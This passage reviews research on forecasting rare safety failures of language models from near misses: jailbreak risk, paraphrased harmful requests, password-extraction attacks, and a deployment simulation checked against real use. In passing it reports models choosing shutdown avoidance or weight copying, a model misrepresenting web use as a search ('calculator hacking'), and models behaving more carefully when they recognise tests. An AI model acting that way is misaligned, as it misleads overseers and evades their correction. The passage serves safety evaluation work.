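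A fixed sentence misses every other way of giving the same information, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when the highest value in the test set was used as the forecast. These errors are smaller partly because the sampling limited how large they could be. With 500 samples, the lowest nonzero estimate is 0.2%, so a forecast between that and 100% can't be off by more than a factor of 500.

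The most useful result is that the forecast was above 0.5 in 75% of cases where the worst query was below 0.5 in the test set but above it in deployment. The forecast would therefore usually have given a warning that the test set alone did not. The 75% figure doesn't measure false alarms, which a developer would also need to know about.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a budget for finding jailbreaks. A tester could write many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

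### Forecasts of misaligned choices

In the second set of experiments, which involved no attackers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business gives a model before users talk to it. The prompts described assistants with various personalities for fields such as sales and medicine. Jones and colleagues combined them with 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability the model assigned to the letter of the misaligned option.

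The line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. On the harder questions, where no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 0.5, the average error was 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline. The line's forecasts were too low 24% of the time, compared with about 90% for the baseline.

When forecasting the share of system prompts that would make the model choose the misaligned option, the line was typically off by a factor of 11 and the baseline by a factor of about 12,500. When Jones and colleagues instead combined answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods were about equally accurate at forecasting the highest score. A method that forecasts individual answers well therefore may not forecast a general tendency well.

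These are forecasts of which answer letter a model will pick, and Jones and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently on open-ended prompts. In the accreditation conflict described earlier, for example, an accurate forecast of the letter would have given no warning of the model's harmful tool calls.

In both sets of experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same generator and were split at random, so the forecasts were never checked on a new kind of query. Jones and colleagues note that new kinds could arise when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it.

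### The same request in other words

Rewording a request is one of the mildest changes a user can make. Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, without telling it to make them more effective. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each version.

Paraphrasing often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. On Phi-4, one query about spreading prejudice had an estimated probability of about one in a million, while its most harmful paraphrase had a probability of 0.19. This is a shift of about 12 on the log-odds scale used for behaviour margins. The Phi-4 query from the last section, with an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹², had a paraphrase that reached 0.0015.

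Ordinary sampling supported these estimates. Angell and colleagues took 100 queries and sampled 100 replies to each original and to its highest-risk paraphrase:

| Model | Original queries with a harmful reply | Highest-risk paraphrases with a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

The comparison is between one original and the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical paraphrase would have a smaller effect. But users of a popular model will word the same request in many ways, so the worst wording matters.

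Estimates over many wordings were much more informative than an estimate for a single one. Angell and colleagues pooled all 7,725 paraphrases, put 30% in a test set and treated the rest as deployment. They wanted the chance that at least one of n new queries would have a harm probability above a threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of test queries at or below τ, then

chance = 1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1% of test queries exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The predictions closely matched the results on the held-out paraphrases.

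This calculation reuses the distribution already measured instead of extrapolating beyond it, so if no test query exceeds τ, the formula gives a chance of zero however many new queries arrive. It therefore suits a developer whose test set already includes some failures. To forecast risks beyond the worst test query, Angell and colleagues point to Jones and colleagues' method, which could take these more realistic estimates of harm as input.

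The random split also made the test easy, because it put paraphrases of nearly every request on both sides. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request went to the deployment side is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. For almost every "unseen" paraphrase, the test set therefore contained several other versions of the same request, written by the same model.

A random split can't test a forecast under distribution shift, because both sets have the same mixture of topics, styles and authors. A harder test would hold out all 25 versions of some requests. An even harder test would estimate risk on Grok's paraphrases and check the forecast on translations, real users' wordings or newly invented jailbreaks.

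### What the test set leaves out

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran an independent test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. They derived the risk score from the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They fitted the line to 44 prompts, forecast the worst case in larger random sets, and repeated this 200 times for each of eleven open models.

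For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true worst-case probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models did not have consistently better or worse forecasts.

This is a warning, though 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used. In a related analysis of one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the worst case among ten times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, but too high with 5,000 or 25,000. More data did not steadily reduce the error, and a developer couldn't have known in advance whether a forecast would be too high or too low.

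Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance variation in the ten highest scores. With the standard way of assigning ranks, this makes forecasts slightly too high on average, which may help explain why only 34% of the misuse forecasts were too low. The second is that the tail may not follow a straight line. The forecast will be too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they approach a ceiling.

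The third cause is a rare kind of query that the test set misses. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an especially effective trick. A random test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. A line fitted to such a test set describes only ordinary queries. Fitting a different curve doesn't help, because the ordinary queries may contain no information about the trick.

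Schwarzer and Niekum also deliberately changed the inputs. They told a small Qwen model to keep a password secret and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with the password. When test and deployment prompts came from the same mixture, forecasts of the worst prompt were typically off by a factor of about 57. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts only from the others, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

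A small overall difference between two sets of queries doesn't guarantee that their worst cases are similar. If two in every 100,000 ordinary queries were replaced with a powerful jailbreak, the average risk and the mix of topics would hardly change, but a deployment of 100,000 queries would have an 86% chance of containing at least one jailbreak. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart.

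The developer can get some protection if they can put an upper bound on how much more common risky queries will become. Suppose that, at every high level of risk, queries above that level are at most ten times as common in deployment as in testing. The developer can then use the forecast for ten times as many queries. In the earlier example, the cautious figure for 100,000 queries would be 0.065, the forecast for a million, instead of 0.017. The line may still be wrong, and a bound of ten is hard to justify when attackers are looking for new methods.

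Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst cases fall closer to the line. In the password game, this reduced the average squared error by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the worst leak probability. It worked about as well in the changed-input version, but the training included samples of the new attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the remedy would work for an unforeseen change.

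Training for predictability can also make failures more likely, because a model that fails reliably is easy to forecast. In an earlier version of the password experiment, which had no safeguard, the forecasts improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

### Near-crashes and crashes with different causes

Road-safety researchers have forecast crashes from near misses in this way for about 20 years. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes an early study (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) that estimated the risk of right-angle crashes at urban junctions from how narrowly vehicles missed each other. The method needs no crash records, but it assumes that risk changes smoothly enough for the pattern to extend to events nobody has observed.

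In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) used simulated near misses to forecast crashes at five junctions in Leeds, then compared the forecasts with police records from 2021 to 2023. They measured in seconds how close the simulated vehicles came to colliding. A crash corresponds to zero seconds, so they fitted a curve to the closest encounters and extended it to zero. When the simulated drivers came from a model trained on real driving, the forecasts agreed with the crash records. With a standard rule-based model of drivers, the method gave no meaningful forecasts. Five junctions are too few to show how accurate the method usually is, but these forecasts were at least checked against real crashes, and most language-model forecasts have had no comparable check.

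An old objection to such forecasts is that minor and severe accidents can have different causes. Most near-collisions might involve drivers who follow too closely and brake in time, while many deaths might involve drivers who fall asleep and never brake. A count of hard braking would then miss the drivers who fall asleep. The 100-Car study is somewhat reassuring, since the factors behind near-crashes were largely those behind crashes. The Leeds results are more mixed. In the realistic simulation, near-crashes predicted real crashes well, but simulated crashes predicted them poorly. The researchers had expected this because driving data contain very few crashes from which a model could learn how they happen.

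The password game shows how the objection applies to language models. Prompts in the mildest family never raised the leak probability above 0.007, while prompts ending in text that an algorithm had optimized against the model raised it above 0.5 for 25 of 40 passwords. The optimized text differs in kind from a mild request, so fixing the model's responses to the highest-scoring mild prompts might do nothing to stop it. A developer who relies on near misses should therefore check what the worst test queries have in common, and test separately for failures that could arise in other ways.

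### Forecasts checked against real use

The best comparison of forecasts with real deployments comes from OpenAI, though it doesn't use near misses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. An automated grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the new model and later compared it with the share in real use. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

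Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Those prompts had all caused misbehaviour in the past, so they are near misses and failures in a loose sense, but they poorly predicted how often a new model would misbehave.

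The strictest test was on GPT-5.4, for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, but on only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is still useful, because a developer mainly needs warning of large changes.

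The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations, which removed any difference in what users asked. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect simulation, the change in users' conversations would have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

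That is encouraging evidence about ordinary distribution shift, at least between releases a few months apart. When Williams and colleagues started from older data, WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The study left out business customers, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files, and it did not test a sudden change in what models can do.

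Real conversations are also less likely than invented test prompts to look like tests to a model. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The rate for simulated deployments was close to the rate for real conversations. A model that recognizes a test may behave more carefully, which would make elicitation probabilities measured on obvious test prompts too low. Extending a line through them would carry that error into the forecast.

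The simulation counts failures, so it will usually miss those too rare for its sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes this limit and proposes a way to estimate rare behaviour without access to a model's internals. Measuring elicitation probabilities on the replayed conversations and extending the line through the highest ones would combine realistic inputs with information from near misses. Alternatively, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. Neither approach would find a failure that depends on a new tool or ability not used in the old conversations.
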